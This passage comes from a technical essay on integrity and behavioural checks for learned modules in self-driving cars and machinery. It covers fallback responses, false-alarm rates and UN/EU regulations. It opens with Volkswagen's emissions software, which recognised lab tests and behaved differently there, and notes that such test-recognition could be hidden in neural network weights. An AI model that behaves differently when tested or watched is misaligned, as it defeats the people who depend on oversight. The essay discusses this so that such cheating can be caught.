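A signature check would have accepted this software, because Volkswagen wrote and released it. The cars also met the emissions limits in the laboratory, so they had behavioural integrity if the stated conditions are those of the laboratory test. They lacked it in ordinary driving, which the test did not cover.

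Road measurements exposed the difference. In a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), West Virginia University researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on several routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*). One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

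School bus cameras provide a similar kind of evidence about robotaxis. They record how the cars behave in ordinary traffic, and the robotaxi company does not control the cameras.

Another way to find such software is to read it. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes a program that searches engine software for known methods of recognising a test. The program found a potential case in more than 400 of about 900 software versions. Contag and colleagues write that regulators had made cheating possible by using standardised tests and measuring only what came out of the exhaust pipe. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, their co-author Kirill Levchenko says of tests on rollers, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." A similar trick would be much harder to find in a neural network, where it could be spread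 over thousands of weights and not appear in any readable instruction.

Jantz and Seltzer's secret, randomly chosen test vectors make cheating harder for an intruder, but not for a manufacturer that writes and signs the learned module, the test vectors and the acceptance ranges. To catch cheating by the manufacturer, someone independent of it would have to choose the tests or measure the cars on the road.

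### Two passes and a collision

Even without cheating, engineers can build an unsafe car from parts that pass their checks. Suppose an arbiter brakes at full force when an object's threat score reaches 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A supplier then delivers a new threat-assessment network that reports scores from 0 to 1. At first the network fails every test, because the acceptance range for a crossing cyclist is still 85 to 100. The test engineers see that the scores are reasonable on the new scale and change the range to 0.85 to 1.

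On the road, the network gives a crossing cyclist a score of 0.92. The arbiter compares 0.92 with a threshold of 70 and does not brake. The arbiter's signature is valid and the network's score is within the acceptance range, so the AND rule permits the car to drive itself, and it hits the cyclist.

A difference in meaning can be harder to notice than a difference in scale. The network's score might be the probability of a collision in percent, while the arbiter's programmers thought it measured how serious the collision would be. A child at the kerb with a 20% chance of stepping into the road would then get a score of 20, and the arbiter would treat a possibly fatal collision as a minor one. As with the confusion of metres and feet, a test that included the real arbiter would reveal this mistake.

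Waymo reported that on faster roads, its cars might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The cars could have passed a test of flood detection alone, because the fault was in how they responded.

### Contracts between parts

Engineers can reduce such mistakes by writing a contract for each connection between two parts. It states which conditions the outputs of one part must meet, so that the programmers of the other part can rely on them. A contract for the threat score might look like this:

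```
scale:      0 to 100
meaning:    probability, in percent, of a collision within 3 seconds
            if the car keeps its speed and direction
minimum:    80 for any object that the car would hit within 2 seconds
age:        at most 0.1 seconds when the arbiter reads the score
no result:  report 100
```

The minimum score reveals the mistake in the example. The scale alone would not, because 0.92 is a valid number between 0 and 100. If the test engineers have to take their acceptance ranges from the contract, a score of 0.92 for a cyclist directly ahead fails the test. They can't adjust the range to suit the new network unless the arbiter's programmers agree to change the contract.

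A contract also makes it possible to draw conclusions about the whole car from separate checks of its parts. Let A be the conditions in the contract, and let P be the requirement that the car brakes at full force for any object it would otherwise hit within 2 seconds. Then

if the network's outputs always satisfy A,

and the arbiter ensures P whenever its inputs satisfy A,

then the two together ensure P.

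In the example, dangerous objects score at least 80 and the arbiter brakes at 70, so P follows. If a later version of the arbiter brakes only at 85, the network still satisfies the contract, but the arbiter no longer ensures P. An object with a score of 82 could then be two seconds away without triggering full braking. The engineers can discover this from the contract and the new arbiter, without running the network.

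Someone who writes a contract by hand may forget a dangerous case or forbid harmless errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculate the contract for their taxiing aircraft. They model the controller and the aircraft's movements but leave out the camera and the network. They first check that the aircraft would stay on the taxiway if the network made no mistakes. A program then works backwards from the states where the aircraft is off the taxiway to find which network outputs could lead there. The result is called the weakest assumption because it forbids only the sequences of outputs that could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

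Suppose the aircraft is left of the centre line. If the network reports that it is to the right, the controller steers further left and the aircraft may leave the taxiway, so the contract forbids this output. If the network reports that the aircraft is in the centre, the controller steers straight ahead. This output is also wrong, but the contract can permit it as long as going straight keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

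Păsăreanu and colleagues can't prove that the network always satisfies the contract, so they propose a monitor that checks the network's outputs during operation. Such a monitor often has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to reject every sequence of outputs that might lead the aircraft off the taxiway, including some that would be harmless from its actual position.

A contract written by hand covers only the cases its writers thought of. Waymo's features for keeping out of the way of buses existed before August 2025, and the fault appeared only when the company changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. A contract between the two parts might have prevented this, but someone would have had to realise that a waiting car could appear to be blocking a school bus. Waymo instead changed the driving software's priorities, so a car is now supposed to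 stay where it is while a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out, even if the car seems to be in the way.

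## What the machine does when a check fails

Under the AND rule in Jantz and Seltzer's patent, a failed check disables autonomy. A parked car can stay where it is, but a car moving at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second, and someone or something has to control it until it stops. The patent allows both checks to run during a drive but lists the same responses as at start-up: manual driving, a complete lockdown or a reset of the learned module.

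The right response also depends on which check failed, because the car should not rely on the failed part to respond to the failure. If the classifier fails its behavioural check, the arbiter can still brake, but it needs another source of information about the road. If the arbiter's signature is invalid, another program has to give the braking command. An altered brake controller is worse, because nearly every response needs the brakes. If only a test vector has an invalid signature, all the driving software may be intact.

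| Response | What must still work | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The part that withholds permission to drive | The car is blocking a road or somebody needs it urgently |
| Hand over to a person | Steering, brakes, manual controls and an alert driver | The driver is asleep or the car has no steering wheel |
| Use a simpler controller | That controller, its sensors, the steering and the brakes | The car is already too close to an obstacle |
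| Stop safely | The brakes, plus steering and some perception if the car leaves its lane | The only place to stop is in fast traffic |
| Reset the learned module | The signed default weights and the hardware that runs them | The car is moving or the module had learned to compensate for wear |
| Shut down entirely | Brakes that hold without power | The car is moving or the drone is in the air |

### Handing over to a driver

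A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. If this takes five seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres under the control of software that has just failed a check. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that estimate during a critical failure whether the driver can take over safely. One system for burst tyres adjusts the driver's share of steering control according to how panicked the driver is.

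Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has no driver to take over. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) reports that dozens of Cybercabs began driving in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and that their passengers cannot take control in an emergency. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) says the car typically has no steering wheel or pedals, although some test versions do.

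The patent's manual mode is not available to a passenger in the standard Cybercab. The touchscreen has a joystick for emergencies, but Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that two people who tried it could not move the car, and that emergency workers have to call Tesla and show a badge to get access. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* that Texas firefighters want federal regulators to require steering wheels in self-driving cars.

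A Tesla Cybercab with a connection or hardware problem flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, according to Tesla's instructions for emergency workers, quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*. Pulling over requires working perception, planning and steering, so this response would suit a lost phone connection better than a detector with altered weights.

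A complete shutdown would leave the Cybercab hard to move. According to Tesla, emergency workers can push it a short distance out of traffic only while it has low-voltage power, and the parking brake engages if that power fails. A tow truck has to lift all four tyres off the ground, because the motor can overheat if the wheels spin.

### Resetting the learned module

Resetting a module to its signed default weights removes an intruder's changes and any faulty behavior the module has learned, but it also removes everything useful it has learned. Suppose a brake controller has learned to apply 1.2 times the usual pressure because the pads are worn. After a reset to the usual pressure, the brakes get only 83% of the pressure they need. If the reset happens while the car is braking for a pedestrian, the car may stop too late.

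The car should reset the module only when it is parked, and then run the behavioural check again before driving itself. If a failing memory chip caused the first failure, it may corrupt the default weights too. The car should also save a copy of the rejected weights before the reset, so that investigators can find out whether someone tampered with them.

Returning to last week's weights would preserve more of the learning. The trusted component could sign a copy each time the module passes its tests and restore the latest one after a failure. However, a habit that develops over months may already be in last week's copy. If the restored module also fails, the car can go back to an older copy and, if necessary, to the default weights.

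### Coming to a safe stop

Engineers call the state that a failing car should reach a minimal risk condition. This usually means standing still somewhere reasonably safe, such as the hard shoulder. Zheng and colleagues define a valid way of getting there by two requirements. If x_k is the car's state at step k, there must be some step K such that

x_k is safe for every k from 0 to K

x_k is a minimal risk condition for every k ≥ K

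The first requirement rules out reaching the hard shoulder by cutting across another car's path. The second means the car must stay stopped, for example by holding its brakes on a slope.

A check can fail too late for any response to prevent a collision. At 50 km/h, the example car needs 12 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so it cannot avoid an obstacle 10 metres ahead if there is no room to steer around it. The car therefore has to keep a safe stop available before anything fails. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that verifies during the drive that the car always has a path to a safe state. This guarantee holds only if other road users behave as the model predicts, for example by obeying traffic rules, so a driver who is following too closely may still hit the car when it brakes as planned.

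The stored path is also useful if the car loses its view of the road. Researchers have tested a "Blind Safe Stop" for a power failure that disables all external positioning. The car can still estimate how far it has travelled and in which direction from the speed of its wheels and the angle of the pinion, a small gear in the steering. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h, it stops after about 24 metres. A one-degree error in direction would put it 42 centimetres off course by then, which is usually still within its lane. But the car would not detect a pedestrian who stepped into that lane after the cameras failed.

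A car that loses part of its view can assume that every area it cannot observe contains an obstacle, and slow down or steer away. Zheng and colleagues describe how a camera-guided machine whose vision fails completely can fall back on motion sensors alone. They also describe a fallback for an aircraft that loses its radio link to the pilot. The onboard computer changes the pilot's last commands only as much as needed to keep the aircraft inside its permitted area.

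All these responses need working brakes or other controls. Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT has redundant braking and steering so that the car remains controllable if a component fails. But if the duplicate controllers run the same software, one bug or malicious update can disable both. The duplicates also add cost and weight, and the logic that switches between them can fail.

### When stopping is the danger

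On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, according to AP. Some cars stopped in fast-moving traffic. In one of them, a screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger got out alone.

Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected failure triggered safety stops, leaving some passengers stuck on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Police reported no injuries. Nobody has said that an integrity check caused the stops, but a failed check that triggered the same response would put passengers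 in the same danger.

A simpler controller, as in Simplex, can avoid such a stop by keeping the car moving slowly. In Tsai and Hariri's simulations, the fallback followed the lane and reduced speed. How well this worked depended on when the monitor switched to it. A monitor that considered only the car's current state used the fallback about 30 times per run on average, often after the mission had already become difficult to complete, and no more missions succeeded than without a monitor. The monitor that predicted where each instruction would lead used the fallback only about five times per run and raised the success rate.

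### 173 false stops a day

The two checks together raise more false alarms than either one alone, and when both rates are small, the combined rate is almost their sum. Let a be the probability that the code check fails in an intact car, and b the same probability for the behavioural check. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

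If a is one in 10 million and b is one in a million, the combined rate is about 1.1 in a million. Nearly all the false alarms come from the behavioural check, so improving the code check would hardly reduce them.

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives for 16 hours a day and runs both checks every second, with a combined false alarm rate of one in a million:

3,000 × 16 × 3,600 = 172.8 million checks a day

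172.8 million × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 173 false stops a day

Each car would stop about once every 17 days, which its passengers might tolerate, but the city would have to deal with 173 stopped cars every day. A fleet of 3,000 cars is realistic, since ABC News reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 driverless cars. Reducing the fleet's total to one false stop a month would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 5 billion.

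Running the checks once a minute would cut false stops to about three a day. But a car at 50 km/h could then travel 833 metres with a fault before the next check. Checking less often makes more sense for code that rarely changes than for a detector that can fail suddenly.

The number of failures on the worst days may also be far above the average. If the operator sends every car an acceptance range that is too narrow, all 3,000 may fail the next check. Fifty crews that each recover two cars an hour could handle 173 failures spread over a day, but if all 3,000 cars failed at once, the last would wait 30 hours.

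### Confirming an alarm before stopping

A car can reduce false stops by repeating the check before it responds. If a check has a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the probability of two false alarms in a row is one in a million, and the probability of three is one in a billion.

In practice, the errors are often not independent. Snow on a camera, unlike a one-off misread of a memory bit, will still be there a second later. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check, requiring three failures in a row before stopping still leaves a quarter of the 173 false stops, or about 43 a day. Testing with a different scene or sensor may help more than repeating the same test.

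Confirmation can also delay the response to a real fault. If errors are independent and each check detects the fault with a probability of 90%, the first three checks all detect it only 73% of the time. Requiring only two alarms out of three raises the chance of a response within three checks to 97%. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 per check, the probability of a false stop under this rule is about three in a million for any group of three checks.

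With one check per second, two more checks take two seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that time and needs another 12 to stop, 40 metres in total. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the first alarm and fully once the alarm is confirmed, the total falls to about 30 metres. If the later checks pass, the car can speed up again, and the passengers lose only a few seconds.

The first response can therefore be mild, such as slowing down and leaving a longer gap. If the alarm persists, the car can move to the slow lane and then pull over. It can reserve hard braking for when it detects immediate danger. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that increases its safety margin continuously as its perception becomes less certain. This avoids sudden switches, but if the system underestimates its uncertainty, the margin will be too small.

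A car with a single threshold may switch back and forth between normal driving and the fallback when a fault is ambiguous. To prevent this, designers can make it harder to leave the fallback than to enter it, for example by requiring the car to pass the check ten times in a row.

While an alarm is unconfirmed, the planner can prepare for both a real fault and a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that calculate several possible futures with a shared first stretch. They find that designers mostly use this method for uncertainty about other road users, and that systems usually respond to internal faults only after detecting them. A car with an unconfirmed alarm could choose a first stretch that keeps both the motorway and the next lay-by within reach, then pull into the lay-by only if the alarm persisted.

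### Immobilising a fleet on purpose

An attacker who cannot take control of a car may still be able to make it fail a check. Under a strict rule, corrupting one stored test vector is enough to disable autonomy. If each car needs fresh approval from a server, disrupting the connection could stop cars whose software is intact. Security engineers call such an attack denial of service. In an interview in 林's *無人計程車最大風險是駭客* (2026), the transport engineer Kara Kockelman calls hacking the greatest risk to driverless cars and says malware could keep them off the road until someone fixes the problem.

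Without an attacker, designers can compare the expected harm of stopping with that of driving on. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm from continuing with a real fault, and S the harm from an unnecessary stop. If stopping prevents H, it is the better choice when

q × H > (1 − q) × S

Suppose a real fault triggers an alarm in one of every 100 million checks, and a false alarm occurs in one of every million. About one alarm in 101 is then real, so stopping is better only if H is more than 100 times S. A collision with a pedestrian may well be 100 times worse than a short delay in a lay-by, but it may not be 100 times worse than stopping without warning in the fast lane of a motorway, where S includes the risk of another collision. A machine with a safer way to stop can therefore reasonably do so on weaker evidence.

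These rates are no longer reliable during an attack, because the attacker chooses when alarms occur and how many cars they affect. If hundreds of cars fail the same check within a minute, they may all have received a malicious update, which would make it dangerous to keep driving. But an attacker may instead have corrupted the cars' test files to immobilise them, and stopping them all at once would achieve that goal.

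Designers can make such attacks less effective without ignoring failed checks. A car can store a second signed copy of its software and test files, then use it to restore a damaged file once the car has parked. It can run its most important checks locally, so that a lost connection does not look like tampering. The operator can release updates to a few cars first to limit how many cars a bad file can affect. If a fleet has to stop, the operator can direct the cars to different parking places instead of leaving them all in their lanes.

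A check that cannot be completed may also justify a milder response than one that detects a change. If the arbiter's digest still does not match after a second reading, the car has good reason to stop using the arbiter. If a server fails to respond, the car might finish its journey at reduced speed and accept no new passengers. The milder response needs a time limit, because an attacker who has altered the software could otherwise block the connection and keep the car driving indefinitely.

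## What vehicle and machinery rules require

The major vehicle and machinery rules mostly set goals and let the manufacturer choose the method. None requires pairing a signature check with stored test scenes, the method in Jantz and Seltzer's patent. A few provisions require the machine itself to check or record something, but more often the manufacturer has to give an authority evidence before selling the machine, or report problems afterwards.

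### Cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155

The EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. They share technical rules under a UN agreement from 1958, which the United States has not joined. One of these rules, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), applies to cars, lorries and other road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit.

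The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for at most three years. It then assesses the risks to the vehicle type, using a list of threats in the regulation. The authority reviews the documents and tests a sample of the protective measures on a real vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. At least once a year after approval, the manufacturer must report on new attacks and confirm that its measures still work.

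The vehicle also needs measures that detect and prevent attacks and preserve data for investigators. The regulation does not explicitly require these to include a signature check on the control code. Its list of threats includes fabricated control software and falsified settings, such as brake data, but the protection listed for both is access control. The only software for which the list explicitly requires authentication and integrity protection is third-party programs, such as entertainment apps. If access control is not sufficient, the manufacturer must add other protection, and a signature check on the arbiter would be an obvious choice.

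In the clearest on-board check, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, partly to stop an attacker from installing an outdated program by replaying old messages.

The regulation does not treat learned modules separately, but the threats it lists to "vehicle data/code" are broad enough to cover an intruder who edits a detector's weights. They do not cover a detector that misses cyclists because it was poorly trained. An attack can matter before it changes how the car drives, because the effects a manufacturer should consider include altered software with no operational effect, like the inactive malicious code in the steering controller.

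### Software versions under UN Regulation 156

The companion rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), governs software updates and requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing them. It covers updates made by cable in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, as the software company itemis explains. For every update, the manufacturer must assess whether the existing approval is still valid.

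An identifier called the RXSWIN shows which approved software configuration a vehicle has. According to the certification company UL Solutions, the RXSWIN for steering software, which comes under UN Regulation 79, would start with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's version number. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state.

A version number is much weaker evidence than a digest, because an intruder can alter the steering program and leave its number unchanged. Regulation 156 therefore also requires the manufacturer to protect updates against tampering and to keep a register with integrity data, such as digests, for each version. An inspector can use the register to check a particular car, but the regulation does not require the car to compute its own digest at every start.

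The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so a detector's weights count as software. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. If the manufacturer signs and sends out a new detector every month, each one counts as an update. When a car adjusts its own weights overnight, the change doesn't fit this definition because the car receives no package. The manufacturer then has no obvious moment to assess the change, even though the car may drive differently the next morning.

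### Automated driving under two new UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. Both rules cover much more of a vehicle's behaviour than Regulations 155 and 156 do.

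According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. The manufacturer must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the simulation tools must themselves meet credibility criteria. These criteria address a weakness in Jantz and Seltzer's scheme, where a dangerous car can pass the check if the simulator has the wrong braking power.

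The manufacturer presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim. For a claim that the car yields to crossing cyclists, the evidence would include simulated crossings at different speeds, repeats of some of them on a track to check the simulator, and records from public roads. An assessor can dispute the claim by pointing out, for example, that none of the cyclists rode at night.

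Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Volkswagen's diesel software supports this approach, since a fixed test is easy to recognise and prepare for. But the manufacturer chooses most of the evidence, and a regulator may find it harder to reject a car after reading a long safety argument than after watching the car fail a physical test.

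The rules also leave open to dispute what counts as acceptable driving. During the negotiations, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report on the cars' performance, and the cars must record safety-relevant data. This monitoring is suited to catching faults like the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

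The relevant requirement for self-diagnosis is 6.1.4.2, which covers faults, malfunctions and abnormalities. Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these terms would mean any failure in the system's ability to perform the driving task. A memory fault that stopped the pedestrian detector from working would qualify, whether or not the detector's digest had changed. A malicious change that was inactive might not qualify, because the car could still drive normally.

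The draft reporting guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* mentions unauthorised changes. One proposal would require manufacturers to report any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, and to keep these reports consistent with Regulation 155 in countries that apply it. This duty applies after release, and a manufacturer could meet it without making the car check its code at every start.

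The safety case for a module that learns in use would have to cover the weights it may have later as well as those it has at approval. The manufacturer could argue that the module can change only within tested limits, or that a monitor stops it from causing harm. If the manufacturer can't support either argument, freezing the weights is the simpler solution.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the process to take only about a month. A guidance document for both rules may follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

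Global Technical Regulation 26 binds carmakers only in countries that put it into national law. Member countries are expected to start that process, but a country that decides against it can give its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China's representative said the country is basing a national rule on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

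The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

### Corruption and control systems in machinery

Machinery law covers warehouse robots, automated forklifts and factory robots. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), number 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes approved road vehicles and aircraft, but not machinery mounted on them, so aviation law covers most of a delivery drone.

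Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, "Protection against corruption", is the closest of these rules to a code-integrity check. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The section therefore covers a flipped memory bit as well as tampering by an intruder, whereas Regulation 155 covers only attacks. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

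If someone raises a warehouse robot's speed limit from 2 to 4 m/s, this section requires the robot to keep evidence of the change, whether a technician or an intruder made it. The section does not prescribe a method. A signature check at start-up could detect the changed file, and a protected log could show when it changed.

Under Section 1.2.1, faults and errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause them. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload. The manufacturer may have to produce this log if an authority asks for it.

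Under the same section, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A robot may learn a faster route between two shelves, but it may not learn to pass workers at 50 centimetres if the safe distance is one metre.

The rules set three further requirements for autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Designers might enforce this limit with a runtime monitor. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery manufacturers, interprets this as storing data each time the safety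 software makes a decision.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the software updates and changes in behaviour that the manufacturer plans. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change that creates a new hazard and requires significant new protection must repeat the conformity assessment. An owner who retrains a robot to lift heavier boxes could become legally responsible for showing that it is still safe.

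### Attempts to delay the machinery rules

A correction moved the regulation's start date from 14 to 20 January 2027. In a paper to the European Commission's expert group, several industry associations asked for mandatory third-party assessment of AI systems to be postponed until at least 24 months after official guidance on the subject was complete. They also wanted the requirements on corruption and logging to start on 11 December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

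Industry groups seeking the two delays argued mainly that manufacturers could not prepare for unclear rules. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned that the necessary technical standards would not arrive until late 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays.

The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not postpone it. The amendment exempts machinery from most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, so that manufacturers do not face two overlapping sets of rules. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational safety, confirms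 in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the main application date is still 20 January 2027.

### The meaning of "self-evolving behaviour"

The machinery regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories of product, two of which concern machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other is machinery with such systems built in, for which the assessment covers only those systems. For both, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

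The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also those that finish learning before sale. Most machine-learning systems in use are of the second kind.

The best argument for the narrow reading is the regulation's wording. A forklift's person detector with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same picture, so its behaviour does not evolve. The regulation's introduction also describes machines that can learn new actions, and risks from an intended evolution of behaviour during the product's life. If the weights are frozen, a signature would already detect any later change to them, so a notified body could add little to the control of such changes.

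The broad reading has a stronger argument from purpose. Inspecting a detector's weights, even frozen ones, does not show whether it recognises a kneeling worker. An independent assessor is useful for this problem, which exists before the first machine leaves the factory. If the narrow reading were right, most machine-learning safety systems would fall outside a category that legislators created because of machine learning. Intertek, which has a commercial interest in such assessments, writes that the term covers much more than many engineers would assume.

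The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, because "self-evolving" would be an odd description of a file that the manufacturer has locked. But the word "partially" makes it risky to rely on this reading for mixed systems. For example, a frozen network with a small adaptive layer would probably count as partially self-evolving.

The choice may matter less for some products. Protective devices that detect people are on a separate list in the regulation, Part B. According to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), a manufacturer can certify a product on that list itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (the EU's recognised technical standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Machinery standards for AI are not yet available, so even a frozen person detector may need outside assessment. The dispute matters more for learned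 safety functions that are on neither list.

The Commission's guide could settle the matter in practice, although it can't bind the courts. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the guide is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that draft chapters on some requirements, dated 18 October, are already available. A manufacturer that wants to sell a learning-based safety system in January can't wait long for the final version.

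### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, gives carmakers guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It complements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers from systems that work as designed. It addresses topics including safety requirements for AI components, the choice of training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. It is voluntary, but a carmaker could use it to prepare the safety case for Regulation 185.

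| Rule | Code-integrity duty | Behavioural duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | On board: detect and prevent attacks, verify messages. Evidence: risk assessment and tests. Reporting: at least once a year | None for faults without an attack | In force |
| UN Regulation 156 | On board: identifiable software version, recovery from failed updates. Evidence: audited update system and register of integrity data | Evidence: assess whether each update affects the approval | In force |
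| UN Regulation 185 | Reporting: threats to safety-relevant control units, under draft guidance | On board: record safety data. Evidence: safety management, safety case and tests. Reporting: performance in use | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | As for Regulation 185, under the same draft guidance | Largely as for Regulation 185 | Adopted, but binding only through national law |
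| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | On board: protect safety software and data, identify versions, log interventions | On board: keep learning within safety limits, record decisions. Evidence: risk assessment and, for some products, third-party assessment | Applies from 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No legal duty | Guidance on evidence for AI safety and on monitoring | Published, voluntary |
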